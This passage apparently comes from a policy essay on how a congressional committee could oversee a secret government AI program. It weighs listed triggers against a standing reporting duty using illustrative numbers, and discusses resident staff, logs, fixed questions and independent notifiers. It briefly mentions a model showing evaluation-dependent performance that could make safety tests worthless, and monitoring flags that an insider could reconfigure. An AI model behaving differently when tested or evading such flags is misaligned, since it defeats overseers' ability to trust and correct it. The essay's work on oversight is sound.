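The total for the hybrid is probably too high. Under a standing duty, officials are more likely to report a theft than a quiet change in who commands the model, so *s* is an average. Suppose they report the five easy events 60 percent of the time and the seven hard ones 17 percent of the time. The standing duty still catches about 4.2 events, but a list would also have caught most of them. The hybrid then catches only about 5.4.

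The list could also lead officials to neglect events that aren't on it. This risk seems real, because the intelligence agencies' rules for written notice center on the kinds of events their statute names. If the chance of reporting an unlisted event fell from 0.35 to 0.10, the hybrid would catch about five events.

| Illustrative assumption | List alone | Standing duty alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
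| Same standing rate, 0.35, for every event | 4.25 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Standing rate of 0.60 for easy events and 0.17 for hard ones | 4.25 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| List makes officials neglect unlisted events, with a rate of 0.10 | 4.25 | 4.2 | 4.95 |

The hybrid does best in all three rows, but this depends on the standing duty being fairly weak. If the standing duty alone caught half of all events, it would catch six, while a hybrid that caused severe neglect of unlisted events would catch only about five. Adding the list would then help only if officials still reported at least a quarter of the unlisted events.

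Counting events equally may also mislead, since a cost overrun probably matters less than a hidden instruction. If each of the seven hard events mattered twice as much as an easy one, the list would cover 5 of 19 points instead of 5 of 12 events. The standing duty would then need a rate of only about 0.22 to match the list. But a committee that cared most about theft might reasonably prefer the list.

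### What critics would say

Critics of a broad duty might say that an important report can get lost among too many others. Suppose the program sends 300 reports a year and the committee's staff can study 60. If they choose at random, they have a one in five chance of studying the one that matters. Competition for members' attention is also growing. Lau and colleagues describe incoming committee chairs promising to investigate subjects ranging from AI companies and data centers to surveillance and the Federal Communications Commission.

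Infrequent reports can hide an event just as well. The Defense Department must brief the defense committees on its cyber operations every quarter, and Malik and colleagues argue that a three-month summary cannot reveal the authorization of any particular operation. They leave out the separate 48-hour notice for sensitive cyber operations, which narrows the gap, but their criticism still applies to operations that do not qualify for that notice.

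The committee can make the reports easier to search. It could require a separate entry for each event, with a sentence on what has changed since the last report, and a monthly statement of what the program's testers, rather than its managers, consider most serious. In a hybrid of the two duties, the program would also report the listed events separately, with their own deadline. These measures would reduce the problem, but officials could still bury something by describing it blandly.

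The worry that a committee may lack technical staff is better founded. Under a standing duty, the Director might report that the model "exhibited evaluation-dependent performance", and a committee without experts would not know that this meant the safety tests might be worthless. A list helps because its drafters have decided in advance some of what matters, and a member can understand that a score has passed a limit without understanding the test.

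O'Keefe's answer is a congressional office for AI research with its own experts, cleared staff and secure computers. He would divide most of the staff between the majority and minority parties, so that each could get advice it trusted, and add some shared nonpartisan staff. The office would examine other people's tests and perhaps run its own. He thinks Congress would be unwise to depend on the Commerce Department's testing center. The center's recent troubles give him some support, since it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. But they also show that even the executive branch has found expertise hard to build, so a new office in Congress might take years to become useful.

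But a list also needs experts to set a limit, such as 10^27 operations, and to notice when better methods let a smaller run produce an equally dangerous model. A committee without technical staff could adopt a good list once but would struggle to keep it current. Until it has that staff, a standing duty combined with a short list is probably safer than a standing duty alone.

Others would object that managers can use a list to see what to avoid. A Director who wants to keep a run of 1.8 × 10^27 operations quiet could train the model to 9 × 10^26, stop, and start again a week later. A drafter can prevent this by counting all training of the same model together, and can prevent other tricks by tying the duty to an action the program must take instead of a judgment it may avoid. Managers may then find a new trick, but a general duty behind the list would still cover it, so the objection is much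 stronger against a list alone than against a hybrid.

The last objection is that telling more people risks leaks. The added risk depends on how many people already know the secret, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 3,000 people work in the program and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 26 percent. If 30 committee members and staff also learn the secret, and each is ten times as likely to leak, the chance rises to about 28 percent. For a fact that only 40 people know, such as the method for bypassing the model's security, adding the same 30 raises the chance from 0.4 to about 3.3 percent. There are no public figures for how often committee members leak compared with officials, so these numbers can't be replaced with real ones.

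The objection is therefore weak for the existence of a training run, which thousands of people may know about. It is considerably stronger for a few technical details, but the committee rarely needs those. Malik and colleagues would have governments confirm that they carried out their internal reviews and describe the target and likely side effects, without sending the underlying evidence. That would protect secrets but tell the committee too little about the imaginary program. The committee could learn that a safety review took place without learning that the Director had overruled it, so the notice should also include whether anyone dissented.

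Other democracies restrict their oversight committees much more, for fear of leaks and interference. Britain's intelligence committee may examine an operational matter only if the committee and the Prime Minister are satisfied that it is not part of an ongoing operation. Australia's committee may not review particular operations at all, and the French committee may not see ongoing operations or the government's instructions about them. Malik and colleagues think committees accept these limits in exchange for access to other secrets. They compared six countries and think at most one, the United States, has a body that could legally receive the notice they propose, and only for operations under intelligence law.

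They prefer Canada's rule. A minister there can block the review of an ongoing activity if the review would do harm, but must give reasons and lift the block when the activity ends. They would add a duty to notify the committee at the time of authorization, so that it knew what the government was keeping from it. This compromise makes sense for an operation that lasts a few days, but a training run can last for months, and the committee would miss its main chance to influence the model while it waited.

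### What would make the program more likely to report?

A legislature can raise the rate *s* without changing the words "fully and currently informed", by making hard events easier to see and giving more people a way to report them.

Resident staff could help most with events that leave no document. Two cleared members of the committee's staff with desks in the program might hear about the telephone order to drop a safeguard or attend the meeting at which the Director overruled the chief tester. Even if they heard nothing, managers would have to consider that they might. But resident staff might come to share the program's aims, as members of the Joint Committee did after years close to the Atomic Energy Commission. Rotating them every year or two would reduce that risk, but they would leave just as they began to understand the work.

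Residents and visiting staff should be able to question engineers privately. Malik and colleagues want committees to have this power, which they model on British practice, because it is easier to write a false notice than to keep up false testimony. A committee member could ask the person named as reviewer whether she read the file, what she weighed and who approved the result. An engineer who invented the answers would have to keep them consistent with her colleagues' answers. Malik and colleagues say they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight. Private questioning also wouldn't reveal an event that the engineers were never told about.

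Access to documents would help where the model itself creates records. Forethought recommends that governments log their use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as official records. It notes that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they automatically create records that other AI systems can search. An auditor could learn from a log when somebody switched off the approval step, even if nobody wrote down why. If the program kept every version of the model's instructions, the auditor could compare them to find the line favoring one official.

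Logs can be handed over only if they exist, and a contractor may have none because companies' contracts with the government often require them to retain no data, according to Forethought. The problem reached Congress in a less secret setting in October 2026, when Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, asked President Trump for a closed briefing on his use of AI chatbots. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they wanted to know how the White House kept the chatbots' inputs and outputs, and about any past incidents that had raised concerns. They were relying on press accounts of the President's conversations with a chatbot, and such accounts would be much less likely for a secret program.

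Reports made inside an agency can help a committee that has access to documents. The House Armed Services Committee's draft for the 2027 defense bill includes an "AI Incident and Vulnerability Reporting Program" for the Defense Department. Whoever first received the program's reports, a committee could compare these dated records with what officials had told it.

A regular schedule costs the least. The committee could meet the Director every month and ask the same questions each time:

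- Who can give the model instructions that override its safeguards?
- Which safeguards did anyone switch off, and for how long?
- Which tests did the program run, and which results did it discard?
- Whose safety advice did the Director reject?
- What new legal advice has the program received about Americans' information?

An official who is asked one of these questions can no longer leave out an event because its importance is in doubt, and must disclose it, refuse to answer or lie. The questions turn several hard events into something close to triggers, without a new law. They also make changes visible, because the committee can follow up if the answer to the first question includes a name in May that was not there in April. A nothing-to-report certificate could cover the same questions. However, a fixed agenda can itself become a list, so the committee should revise it and leave time for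 anything that does not fit.

Independent notifiers matter most when the Director is the problem. The law could let the program's inspector general tell the committee that something was wrong without describing it, as Michael Atkinson did with the Ukraine complaint. Forethought also wants national security whistleblowers to be able to speak to Congress, and more capacity for GAO to audit AI in secret work. Warnings could also come from the people who assess the program's risks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a risk-monitoring team, separate from the managers who control the risks, to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. It also recommends that Congress authorize a board of technical experts to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for the system. If the law let the board and the monitoring team write to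 the committee directly, the Director could not hide a dissent from the committee, even after overruling it.

Forethought suggests that systems automatically flag suspicious AI behavior to a court or congressional committee. These flags would not depend on anyone's courage to report, but they would depend on how the software was configured, and someone who can hide an instruction in the model might also be able to change that configuration.

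The value of extra notifiers depends on how independent they are. If the Director still reports 35 percent of events, and a resident staff member and an inspector general each report a quarter of the events the others miss, the chance that the committee hears about an event is 1 − 0.65 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 63 percent. A standing duty alone would then catch about 7.6 of the twelve events and a hybrid about 8.7, compared with 4.25 for the list. But if both notifiers learn of events only through the Director's weekly meeting, they will miss whatever the Director keeps off its agenda, and the rate could stay close to 35 percent. The law should therefore give each notifier separate access to the program's people and records, and make it hard for the officials they report on to dismiss them.
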